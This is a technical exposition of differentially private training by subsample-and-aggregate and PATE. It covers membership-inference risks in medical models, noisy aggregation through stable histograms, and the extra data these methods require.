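# Subsample-and-aggregate and PATE: the data cost of training models privately on split data

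## Differential privacy and the problem of training on private data

Subsample-and-aggregate is a method for learning from private data without exposing the people in it. An analyst splits the data into disjoint parts, called shards, runs an ordinary learning procedure on each shard, and publishes only a noisy summary of the results. Kobbi Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Adam Smith introduced it in 2007. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to neural networks as PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). In PATE, networks trained on separate shards vote on labels, and another network, which is safe to publish, learns from the noisy results. Both methods satisfy differential privacy, the standard mathematical definition of privacy for computations on personal data. Both need more data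 than training on the whole dataset would, because each run of the learning procedure uses only one shard.

### What trained models reveal

Such methods are needed because a trained network can reveal the records it learned from. Networks tend to be slightly more confident on records from their training set than on new ones, and an attacker who holds a record can use the difference to work out whether it was in the set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined this attack, called membership inference, in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, and explained that if a model concerns a particular disease, learning that a patient's record was used to train it can reveal the patient's diagnosis. The attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the target's data (from a cyberattack, say) and computers that run comparable models, according to the Technical University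 of Munich (TUM) in *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026).

That press release accompanied the most detailed audit so far. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) ran the attack on seven clinical datasets and measured its success for each patient. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They then compared how confident models were on a given record when they had trained on it and when they had not. Their score, the area under the curve (AUC), is here the probability that a model from the first group is more confident than one from the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One dermatology dataset had about 16,500 images and no patient identifiers, so each image counted as one patient. With the smallest network, no patient reached an AUC of 0.95. As the networks grew in capacity, the share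 of patients who did rose to 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 10. Averages over whole datasets hid most of this because the attack did little better than guessing for the typical patient.

Language models can leak their training text. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. Across 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers deliberately left in identifiers that hospitals normally remove first, so the count overstates what a typical deployment would expose. In a related model, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass over the data, while performance on held-out records was still improving,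 so training for too long was not the only cause.

Some training regimes leak much less than others. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 language models of up to a billion parameters to run one of the strongest known attacks at scale. With a single pass over a large dataset, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. When they halved the dataset and made two passes, AUC for one small model rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records is closer to the second case.

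Developers can't detect leakage from test accuracy either. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers on top of a fixed chest X-ray network. The attacker's AUC was 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a small neural network, though their diagnostic scores were similar, at 0.772 and 0.766 respectively. Developers can therefore reduce leakage with almost no loss in diagnostic performance, and Askari and Golnari recommend simpler classifiers or shorter training to do so. Still, 0.694 is well above chance, and measuring leakage against today's attacks puts no limit on what a later attack could achieve.

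### The definition

Differential privacy limits all attacks, including those nobody has thought of. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. The US Census Bureau and Google have since used it on real data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) provides official US guidance on assessing such guarantees.

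Call two datasets neighbouring if one turns into the other by adding or removing a single record. (Some papers replace one record with another instead, which changes constants but not the arguments.) A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets $x$ and $x'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta.$$

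Under this definition, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small slack $\delta$. The slack has to be far smaller than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records, because $\delta = 1/n$ would allow a procedure to publish one randomly chosen record in full, even with $\varepsilon = 0$ (under the replacement convention).

To see what a value of $\varepsilon$ means, it helps to look at the attacker's error rates. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, give the definition in that form. Let $P_{FP}$ be the chance that an attacker wrongly declares a record a member and $P_{FN}$ the chance that the attacker misses a real member. Then

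$$P_{FP} + e^{\varepsilon} P_{FN} \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{and}\quad e^{\varepsilon} P_{FP} + P_{FN} \ge 1-\delta.$$

With $\delta$ close to zero, adding the two inequalities gives $P_{FP} + P_{FN} \ge 2/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. An attacker who starts from even odds is therefore right with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in odds, $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Best possible accuracy from even odds | Most members an attacker can catch at 1% false alarms |
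|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

When ε is 0.1, an attacker learns almost nothing about whether a particular person's data was used in training. When ε is 1, the attacker may learn something but can't confidently identify many people whose data was used. When ε is 8, a common value in private deep learning, the definition by itself guarantees almost no protection.

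These are upper limits, though, and measured attacks often fall short of them. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, attacked a billion-parameter language model that they had adapted to two datasets unlike its original training text. Average AUC fell from 0.98 without privacy to 0.73 at $\varepsilon = 8$, although it was still 0.98 for one adaptation method on one of the datasets. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the average was 0.61, which is above the maximum of about 0.525 that the definition allows, so it presumably reflects something besides the influence of single records, perhaps sampling noise or a difference between the member and non-member texts.

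### A count with Laplace noise

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, one record each, and wants to publish how many have diabetes. The true count is 1,300, and removing any one patient's record either leaves it unchanged or lowers it to 1,299. A function's sensitivity, written $\Delta$, is the most that one record can change its value, over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. For a count, $\Delta = 1$.

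The hospital publishes the count plus a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$, whose density at $z$ is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|z|/\Delta}$. If the patient has diabetes, the density at any published value $y$ is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|y-1300|}$ with the patient in the data and to $e^{-\varepsilon|y-1299|}$ without. The two distances differ by at most 1, so the densities differ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires when $\delta = 0$.

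The average error is $1/\varepsilon$, which at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ means 10 patients, or a tenth of a percentage point in the estimated share of diabetics. If these patients are a sample from a larger population, sampling error is about a third of a point. So privacy adds little error to a simple count once the dataset is large, but private training reduces a model's accuracy much more.

### Post-processing, composition and group privacy

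Differential privacy has a property called post-processing, which means that computing something from a private output can't weaken the guarantee unless the computation uses the original data again. This holds because any event concerning the computed result is also an event concerning the private output, and the inequality already covers every event of that kind. If a set of labels is private, a developer can train a network on them, publish its weights and let the public query it without limit, all without weakening the guarantee.

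Going back to the data does cost more. If each of $T$ releases is $\varepsilon_0$-differentially private, then all of them together are $T\varepsilon_0$-differentially private at worst. A sharper composition bound accepts a small $\delta$ in exchange for a smaller total. Papernot and colleagues use the form

$$\varepsilon = T\varepsilon_0^2 + \varepsilon_0\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

A hundred releases at $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$ then have a total $\varepsilon$ of 5.8 instead of 10, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. A thousand have a total between 26 and 27 instead of 100, with $\delta = 10^{-6}$. A total of 26 still gives no useful protection, so any scheme that answers many questions has to limit how many it answers or find a way of accounting that assigns less privacy loss to each.

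Group privacy covers changes to several records. Two datasets that differ in $m$ records are linked by a chain of $m$ single-record changes, each of which can multiply probabilities by up to $e^{\varepsilon}$. The privacy parameter for the group is therefore $m\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ grows too.

This matters because one person often contributes several records. In one mammography dataset that Knolle and colleagues audited, 19,429 women contributed 360,159 images, an average of about 18.5 each. If a developer trains with $\varepsilon = 1$ per image, a woman with 18 images has a guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 18$, and $e^{18}$ is about 66 million. In practice the loss was much milder. Most patients stayed within the limit for a single record even when they had contributed several, and some exceeded it only at $\varepsilon = 1$.

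The repeats do not have to be exact. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-copy of a text can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and one patient's scans or notes tend to resemble each other. The remedy is to define neighbouring datasets by person, so that they differ by everything one person contributed. For a count of images, this multiplies the noise by the largest number of images any person may contribute.

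### Why noise cannot go straight onto a network's output

The diabetes count clearly has $\Delta = 1$, but sensitivity is much harder to bound for a function that trains a network on the dataset and reports its prediction for one fixed X-ray. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (Steinke and Steinke, 2025) uses a function of this kind as its example of code too complicated to analyse. Laplace noise requires a guaranteed limit on how far any one record, in any dataset, can move the prediction. Training takes thousands of steps, each dependent on the ones before, and nobody has a useful limit for a deep network. If the prediction is a probability, the only safe choice is its whole range, $\Delta = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise would then be as large, on average, as the gap between "certainly healthy" and "certainly ill".

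For most patients, one record has little influence on a model's predictions. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of models trained with and without a patient's past records on the same patient's later ones. The average shift was small, but some predictions moved by over 70 percentage points. These shifts reflect a patient's whole history, so a single record may have less effect. Differential privacy has to protect unusual patients as well, and noise scaled to the average shift would leave them exposed.

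The hospital also can't set the noise by the largest shift it measures in its own data, because the noise level would then depend on the data and could itself reveal information about someone. Some methods address this problem. Smooth sensitivity, for example, replaces the measured shift with an upper bound that changes little from one dataset to the next. But as Steinke and Steinke point out, such methods require either careful analysis of the function or evaluations on exponentially many datasets, and here every evaluation is a full training run.

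One way to train privately is to change the training procedure so that it limits each record's influence. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) does this by clipping gradients and adding noise to them. Subsample-and-aggregate keeps the training procedure unchanged and instead changes which data each run receives.

### One record, one model

Suppose the hospital splits its 10,000 patients into 100 shards, with all of a patient's records in the same shard, and trains one network on each. Removing any one patient leaves 99 of the networks unchanged, though the remaining one may change completely. If the hospital then counts the networks' votes on a diagnosis, the changed network still has only one vote, so the count for each diagnosis changes by at most 1. The sensitivity is therefore known again, however the networks are trained, and this bound covers all of a patient's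 records without requiring extra noise.

The drawback is that each network has learned from 100 patients instead of 10,000. Splitting the data this way raises the sample complexity, which is the number of records a method needs to reach a given accuracy. If ordinary, non-private training needs $N$ records, and every shard has to be large enough to train a good model by itself, then splitting into $k$ shards raises the requirement to about $kN$. And $k$ has to grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, because the noise on the vote has size around $1/\varepsilon$ and would otherwise hide the result. A small $\delta$ adds another factor of $\log(1/\delta)$. With $N = 10{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the multiplier $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\delta)$ is about 138, so private training would need roughly 1.4 million records, ignoring constant factors.

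## Splitting the data and combining answers with a stable histogram

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith presented subsample-and-aggregate at a conference in June 2007, in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, under the name "sample and aggregate". They wanted a method that works for any function without a new proof each time. The paper's other technique, smooth sensitivity, needs a separate analysis of each function, which is impractical for a service where users submit their own programs to run on private data. Sample and aggregate makes such a service possible because its privacy proof assumes nothing about the program.

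The motivating case for sample and aggregate was k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups and reports the centre of each. On some datasets, moving a single point shifts the best centres across much of the data's range, so noise large enough to hide that point would also hide the centres. But when the groups are well separated, a random sample has nearly the same centres as the whole dataset. Sample and aggregate gives accurate answers for any function whose value on a random sample is similarly close to its value on the whole dataset.

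In the full version of the paper (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011), the analyst draws $m$ random subsets of $n/m$ records each and evaluates the function $f$ on every subset. An aggregation function then picks, roughly, the result with the smallest ball around it that contains just over half of the others. The analyst adds noise scaled to the smooth sensitivity of this aggregation function, which has a known formula whatever $f$ is. The answer is accurate if a random subset gives a result close to the value of $f$ on the whole dataset at least three quarters of the time.

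They drew the subsets independently to simplify the analysis, so one record can appear in several. Almost certainly no record appears in more than $\sqrt{m}$ of them, but hiding a change to $\sqrt{m}$ results requires many subsets. For an answer with $d$ coordinates, the accuracy theorem requires more than $4d^2/\varepsilon^2$. With disjoint shards, a record can change only one result, so the number of shards has to grow only like $1/\varepsilon$. Later descriptions of the method generally use disjoint shards.

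### The stable histogram

If the shards' results can be exactly equal, as labels can, the simplest way to combine them is to count how often each one occurs. But there may be too many possible results to go through. *The Correlated Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (2024) gives the example of possible search phrases, most of which people never search for. A stable histogram saves work by ignoring every value with a count of zero. Balcer and Vadhan (2018), in *Differential Privacy on Finite Computers*, credit the idea to Korolova, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Ntoulas in 2009 and the explicit algorithm to Bun, Nissim and Stemmer in 2016.

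Applied to subsample-and-aggregate, it works as follows.

1. Assign each person to one of $k$ shards, for example by an independent random draw. (Cutting a sorted list into equal pieces won't do, because removing one person could shift many others into a different shard.)
2. Run the learning procedure on each shard and collect the results $y_1, \dots, y_k$.
3. For each value $y$ that occurs at least once, count the shards that returned it. Call the count $c_y$.
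4. Add independent Laplace noise of scale $2/\varepsilon$ to each of these counts.
5. Publish the values whose noisy count exceeds the threshold
$$\tau = 1 + \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$
together with their noisy counts, and publish nothing about the rest.

If several values pass the threshold, the analyst takes the one with the largest noisy count. This is post-processing and costs no privacy.

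### Why the release is private

If a patient leaves the dataset, at most one result changes, because only one shard contained that patient. If that result changes from "pneumonia" to "tuberculosis", the count for pneumonia falls by one, the count for tuberculosis rises by one, and all other counts stay the same. Since two counts can change, each may use only half of the privacy budget, so the noise has scale $2/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

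Suppose the count for pneumonia is $c$ with the patient and $c-1$ without, where $c \ge 2$. Either way, at least one shard returns pneumonia, so the analyst adds noise to the count. With noise of scale $2/\varepsilon$, changing the count by one changes the density at any noisy value by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. Comparing the noisy count with the threshold is post-processing, so it can't increase this factor.

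The case $c = 1$ is different. Here the patient's shard is the only one that returned pneumonia, and without the patient the value does not occur at all. Its probability of being in the output is then exactly zero. With the patient it is positive, and no factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ can turn zero into a positive number. The definition of privacy allows such an event only within the slack $\delta$, so the threshold has to make it sufficiently rare. A Laplace variable $Z$ of scale $2/\varepsilon$ exceeds a positive number $t$ with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-\varepsilon t/2}$, and therefore

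$$\Pr[1 + Z > \tau] = \Pr\!\left[Z > \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right] = \frac12 \cdot \frac{\delta}{2} = \frac{\delta}{4}.$$

This is within the $\delta/2$ allowed for each count. The same reasoning applies to tuberculosis, with the two datasets swapped. Each count is therefore $(\varepsilon/2, \delta/2)$-differentially private, and by composition the whole release is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private.

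Suppose one shard returns the name of a very rare disease because of one patient in it. If the hospital published every value that occurred, even with heavy noise on the counts, the name alone would reveal that patient's presence. With the threshold and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the hospital publishes the name with probability one in four million.

The hospital could avoid $\delta$ by adding noise to every possible value, including those with a count of zero. But among $M$ empty bins, the largest noise is typically around $(2/\varepsilon)\ln M$, and the true winner's count has to exceed it. With two diagnoses, this noise is small. If each result is a file of 1,000 bits, then $\ln M$ is about 693, while $\ln(1/\delta)$ is only 13.8 for $\delta = 10^{-6}$. Balcer and Vadhan also proved that a threshold of this order is unavoidable, because when the list of possible values is long enough, any private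 method that publishes only a limited number of bins has an error of order $\min(\log M, \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ on some bin. Some histograms with $\delta = 0$ publish few bins, and *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) shows how to compute one quickly, but their error grows with $\log M$.

### Where the factor of 1/ε comes from

The threshold determines how many shards must agree. Suppose $c$ shards return the same value, with $c$ above $\tau$. The hospital fails to publish it if the noise pulls the count down to $\tau$ or below, which happens with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-\varepsilon(c-\tau)/2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerable failure probability $\beta$ and solving for $c$ gives

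$$c = \tau + \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{2\beta} = 1 + \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\beta\delta}.$$

If all shards agree, $c$ is also the number of shards $k$. Balcer and Vadhan's version needs slightly more, about $2 + (2/\varepsilon)\ln(2/(\beta\delta))$. They restrict the noise to whole numbers because ordinary computer arithmetic only approximates Laplace noise, and an attacker can exploit the rounding.

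Each of the $k$ shards needs the $N$ records that ordinary training requires, so the total is

$$n = kN \approx N \cdot \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\beta\delta}.$$

This is the 1/ε blowup, which multiplies the data requirement, whereas privacy for the diabetes count added only a fixed number of patients. The noise is similar in size in both cases, but it is measured in patients for the diabetes count and in whole shards here. Hiding one patient's influence therefore takes dozens or hundreds of trained models, each with its own $N$ patients.

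The number of shards depends only logarithmically on $\delta$ and $\beta$, so they affect it less than $\varepsilon$ does. Reducing $\delta$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$ at $\beta = 0.01$ raises the number of shards by about 37%, while dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten raises it almost tenfold. For $N = 10{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the multiplier $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\delta)$ gave 1.4 million records, but the full formula, with its constants, gives 3.7 million for a 99% chance of success.

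*Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time* (Brown, Linder et al., 2026) uses this construction as the baseline for judging newer methods. In its example, a researcher wants only one coefficient from a linear regression with $d$ variables. Ordinary least squares needs about $d$ records to estimate any coefficient meaningfully, so every shard needs that many, and the total is at least of order $(d/\varepsilon)\log(1/\delta)$. Some methods save data by running the procedure on overlapping subsets, as Steinke and Steinke do, but they need many more runs.

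### An example with 60,000 records

Suppose a hospital has 60,000 records, one per patient, and wants to publish a single label, such as the diagnosis for one X-ray. It sets $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and wants a 99% chance of getting an answer, so $\beta = 0.01$.

| | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 30 | 291 |
| Shards needed if all agree | 38 | 370 |
| Records in each shard | about 1,580 | about 162 |
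| Shards needed if three quarters agree | 51 | 493 |
| Records in each shard | about 1,180 | about 122 |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, each model learns from about 1,580 patients, under 3% of the data. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it learns from 162. If the task requires 1,000 records per model, the hospital can make at most 60 shards, and the formula then requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least about 0.62, even if all the models agree.

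If only three quarters of the shards agree, the winning label still needs 38 or 370 votes, so the hospital needs a third more shards, each a quarter smaller. If the hospital doesn't anticipate the disagreement and makes 38 shards, 29 agree. That count is just under the threshold, so the hospital gets an answer only 30% of the time. With 278 votes out of 370 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chance of an answer is 26%.

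In practice the hospital doesn't know how many shards will agree. If each shard's model independently returns the winning label with probability three quarters, 55 shards are enough at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 496 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. But adding shards to make up for disagreement can increase it, because models trained on fewer records tend to agree less. For a hard task and a small $\varepsilon$, there may be no number of shards that works.

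When the method fails, it usually publishes nothing, which is safer than publishing a wrong label. With 51 shards at $\varepsilon = 1$, even if all 13 dissenting shards choose the same wrong label, that label passes the threshold only about once in 10,000 attempts. But if the learning procedure makes the same mistake on most shards, the hospital will publish that mistake with high probability.

These figures are for one label. A hospital that wants many labels has to divide its privacy budget among them or use a more economical procedure. *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (2018) gives one that spends most of its budget on contested queries, with a similar three-quarters condition for a stable answer. If at most $u$ of $q$ queries are contested, it uses

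$$k = \frac{136}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{4qu}{\min(\delta, \beta/2)}\right)\sqrt{u\ln(2/\delta)}$$

shards. For 1,000 queries and $u = 1$, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and the same $\delta$ and $\beta$ as above, that is about 11,450 shards, or five records in each. The constant 136 is probably much larger than necessary, but the formula shows how far a general guarantee can be from something that a hospital could use.

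### What can be counted

Labels are the easiest results to count because they come from a short list and often coincide. When the list is short and public, the hospital doesn't need the threshold or $\delta$. It can add noise of scale $2/\varepsilon$ to every label's count, including the zeros, and publish the label with the largest noisy count. For two labels and unanimous shards, a 99% chance of the right answer takes 11 shards at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 104 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. That is less than a third of what the stable histogram needs, but it still grows like $1/\varepsilon$. Brown and colleagues note that this growth holds for every variation of the histogram. They know of methods that avoid the $1/\varepsilon$ factor for particular statistical tests, but these rely on detailed knowledge of how the data are distributed.

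Real-valued estimates from different shards almost never match exactly. If the estimated drop in blood pressure from a drug is 4.3127 units on one shard and 4.3131 on another, each value has a count of one, and the hospital publishes nothing. So the hospital has to divide the number line into bins first and count the estimates in each.

Brown and colleagues analyse this case. Suppose that with $N(\alpha) + \log(1/\beta)/\alpha^2$ records, the ordinary estimate is within $\alpha$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\beta$. They use bins of width $\alpha$ and make each shard large enough for its estimate to be within $\alpha$ at least four times in five. The good estimates then lie in at most three neighbouring bins. The stable histogram picks one of the three with probability $1-\beta$, and the analyst publishes its midpoint, which is within $3\alpha$ of the truth. The total data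 requirement is of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\beta\delta}\left(N(\alpha) + \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right).$$

The number of shards needed has the same order of magnitude as for labels, but it is larger because the correct answers can be split among several bins. If four fifths of the shards are right and their answers are spread evenly over three bins, each bin has only 4/15 of all the answers. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the hospital would need about 142 shards just to get one of these bins over the threshold with 99% probability, and each shard would have around 420 records instead of 1,580. Wider bins reduce the splitting but give a coarser answer.

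When the answers are numbers, the simplest alternative to counting is to average them. *Differentially Private Methods for Releasing Results of Stability Analyses* (2021) explains that if $f$ has sensitivity $\Delta$, its average over $k$ shards has sensitivity $\Delta/k$. For example, averaging the predicted probabilities of 100 networks requires noise with an average size of 0.01 at $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with 1 for a single network. The number of shards still has to grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ to keep the noise constant. The published average also estimates what the procedure gives on a small dataset, which may differ systematically from what it gives on the whole dataset.

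This difference determines how much data averaging wastes. Averaging cancels the shards' random errors but leaves any error they share. Shard estimates of a quantity such as mean blood pressure have no systematic error, so their average is as accurate as the mean of the whole dataset. If a procedure is consistently wrong on small datasets, it needs large shards, and adding more shards does not help. Ramsay and Spicker (2025) show formally, in *Improved subsample-and-aggregate via the private modified winsorized mean*, that the best number of shards depends on the bias of each shard's estimate.

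An average also needs limits on the results, since one record could otherwise change its shard's result to any value. Nissim and colleagues show that a median works well for numbers in a known range. If two thirds of the results lie in a short interval, so does the median, and it stays there when a few results change, so it needs little noise. Ramsay and Spicker instead start from a winsorized mean, which replaces extreme values with less extreme ones before averaging. Their method uses half of the shard results to estimate a low and a high quantile privately, clips the other half to that range, and adds noise to the average in proportion to the range's width. It works with loose guesses about where the results lie, whereas the older clipped and winsorized means need tight limits to achieve $\delta = 0$. In Ramsay and Spicker's tests, common private estimators for averages of several quantities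 at once performed poorly as aggregators, even on a dataset of 2,300 people.

Trained networks are much harder to combine. Two networks trained on different patients almost never have identical weights, so every count would be one. Grouping the weights into bins doesn't help, because all the parameters would have to land in their most common bins at once. If a model has only 1,000 parameters and each does so 99% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all 1,000 do is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. Two networks can also compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, which makes their weights look unrelated. Nissim and colleagues had a similar problem with cluster centres, which have no natural order, and solved it by measuring distance under the best matching of one set of centres to the other. But their method requires $4d^2/\varepsilon^2$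 subsets, which is 4 million for 1,000 parameters at $\varepsilon = 1$. PATE therefore has the networks vote on labels instead of combining their weights.

### Learners that return the same model

Some learning procedures do return exactly the same model from different datasets, and for these the stable histogram can publish the model itself. Bun, Livni and Moran (2021), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, call the property global stability. A procedure $A$ is $(N, \eta)$-globally stable on a distribution $D$ if there is a single model $h$ with

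$$\Pr_{S \sim D^N}[A(S) = h] \ge \eta,$$

where $S$ is a fresh sample of $N$ records. Differential privacy concerns what happens when one record changes. Global stability concerns what happens when all of them change, and in that respect it is a much stronger demand. On the other hand, $\eta$ can be far below one.

A procedure that chooses from a finite list of models always has some global stability. If a hospital wants to know which of ten existing risk scores suits its patients best, the procedure picks one of the ten on each shard, so at least one score is picked with probability 0.1 or more. In general, $\eta$ is at least one divided by the length of the list.

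The model that comes up often is also likely to be accurate, provided that the procedure always returns a model that fits its own sample perfectly. Let $\alpha$ be the error rate of $h$ on new data. Then $h$ fits a random sample of $N$ records perfectly with probability $(1-\alpha)^N$. The procedure returns $h$ only when $h$ fits, so $\eta \le (1-\alpha)^N \le e^{-\alpha N}$, which rearranges to

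$$\alpha \le \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the error rate is at most 0.23%, because a model that is often wrong can't appear in a tenth of all samples by luck.

About $\eta k$ of the $k$ shards return $h$, so the hospital needs $1/\eta$ times as many shards as it would with complete agreement. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, it needs about 380 shards, and somewhat more to allow for chance. In exchange, it gets a complete model instead of a single label.

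Bun and colleagues showed that every family of models with a finite Littlestone dimension $d$, including infinite families, has a globally stable learner and therefore a private one. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that the best possible learner can be forced to make when it learns from one example at a time and some model in the family is always right. Alon and colleagues had already proved the converse in 2019, so families with an infinite dimension have no private learner. Linear classifiers on real-valued data are an example, although they are easy to learn without privacy.

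The guarantee comes at an extraordinary price, because the number of records is of order

$$\frac{2^{\tilde O(2^d)} + \log(1/(\beta\delta))}{\alpha\varepsilon},$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those, a family with $d = 5$ already has a first term of $2^{32}$, over four billion. The stability that Bun and colleagues could prove is correspondingly tiny, with $\eta$ around $2^{-2^{O(d)}}$. According to Hopkins and Moran (2025), in *The Role of Randomness in Stability*, later work improved this to about $2^{-\text{poly}(d)}$ times a power of the target error. Hopkins and Moran extended it to data that no model in the family fits perfectly, with a sample requirement that is exponential in a polynomial of $d$.

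They also describe a general way to turn a globally stable procedure for any statistical task into a private one. It runs the procedure about $\log(1/\beta)/\eta^2$ times to find a frequent result, and repeats this whole search about $\log(1/\delta)/(\eta\varepsilon)$ times on separate data, so that one record can affect only one search. The total is

$$N \cdot \frac{\log(1/\delta)\log(1/\beta)}{\eta^3\varepsilon}.$$

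Ignoring constants, at $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 0.01$ this multiplies the data needed by about 500 when $\eta = 0.5$ and by about 64,000 when $\eta = 0.1$. A value of 0.5 is the best possible, because no procedure for a non-trivial task can have a higher global stability on every distribution. For example, suppose there are two possible answers, and the distribution changes gradually from one where the first is right to one where the second is. The probability of returning the first answer then falls gradually from near one to near zero, so at some point it must equal one half.

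## Trading extra computation for less data

Subsample-and-aggregate is a black-box method, meaning that it can run a learning procedure on any dataset but assumes nothing about how the procedure works. With enough computing power, a black-box method can avoid multiplying the amount of data needed. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2025) describes one that needs only about $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\delta)$ more records than ordinary training. Ignoring constants, that is 138 extra records at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, whereas subsample-and-aggregate needs 138 times as many records as ordinary training.

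Their method, Sens-o-Matic, runs the procedure on the whole dataset and on subsets that leave out up to about 138 records in this example. With high probability, its answer lies between the smallest and largest results on these subsets, so it is accurate when removing that many records makes little difference. The analyst only has to supply the procedure and a finite range of possible results.

Sens-o-Matic never adds records, because it's impossible to test every possible patient, and a single absurd blood pressure reading can change an average by any amount. Removing real readings is much safer, since removing 138 of 10,000 changes the average by at most 1.4% of the difference between the highest and lowest readings.

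But the method needs too many runs to be usable. A dataset of 60,000 records has about $8 \times 10^{110}$ subsets that leave out exactly 30 records. Linder and colleagues proved that no method with the same guarantee can use far fewer runs.

### Training sets that overlap

In October 2025, Steinke and Steinke described a range of methods between these two extremes. They start from group privacy. Changing a few records can't change a private method's output much, so the method also has to work when someone has corrupted a few records. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) shows that, for estimating a single number, the best possible error under $\varepsilon$-differential privacy is essentially the best possible error with $1/\varepsilon$ corrupted records, up to a logarithmic factor in the number of corrupted records.

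Let $t$, roughly $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\delta)$, be the number of corrupted records the method must tolerate. If the hospital makes $t+1$ disjoint shards, $t$ corrupted records always leave at least one shard clean. Steinke and Steinke preserve this property with larger, overlapping training sets.

1. Choose $k$ groups of $m$ records to leave out, such that every set of $t$ records lies entirely inside at least one group. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design.
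2. For each group, run the learning procedure on the other $n-m$ records. Whichever $t$ records someone has corrupted, at least one run used none of them.
3. Combine the results with the shifted inverse mechanism, which Fang, Dong and Yi introduced in 2022.

An ordinary vote would fail in step 3 because one record can belong to most of the training sets and so change most of the votes. The shifted inverse mechanism counts records instead of votes. Suppose each run labels a fixed X-ray "healthy" or "ill". Discarding a record also discards every run that used it, and the mechanism computes the smallest number of records the hospital must discard to eliminate every run that returned "ill".

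If all runs returned "healthy", this number is zero. If all returned "ill", it is at least $t+1$, because at least one run remains after the hospital discards any $t$ records.

The number has sensitivity 1, meaning that one patient changes it by at most 1. Runs that need a patient's record count as missing until that patient joins. The runs that then appear can't lower the number, and the hospital can eliminate all of them by discarding the new record. The hospital can therefore add Laplace noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ to the number and report "ill" if the result exceeds $(t+1)/2$. When all runs agree, the report is wrong with probability at most $\tfrac12 e^{-\varepsilon(t+1)/2}$. For $t = 30$, this bound is 1% at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.25.

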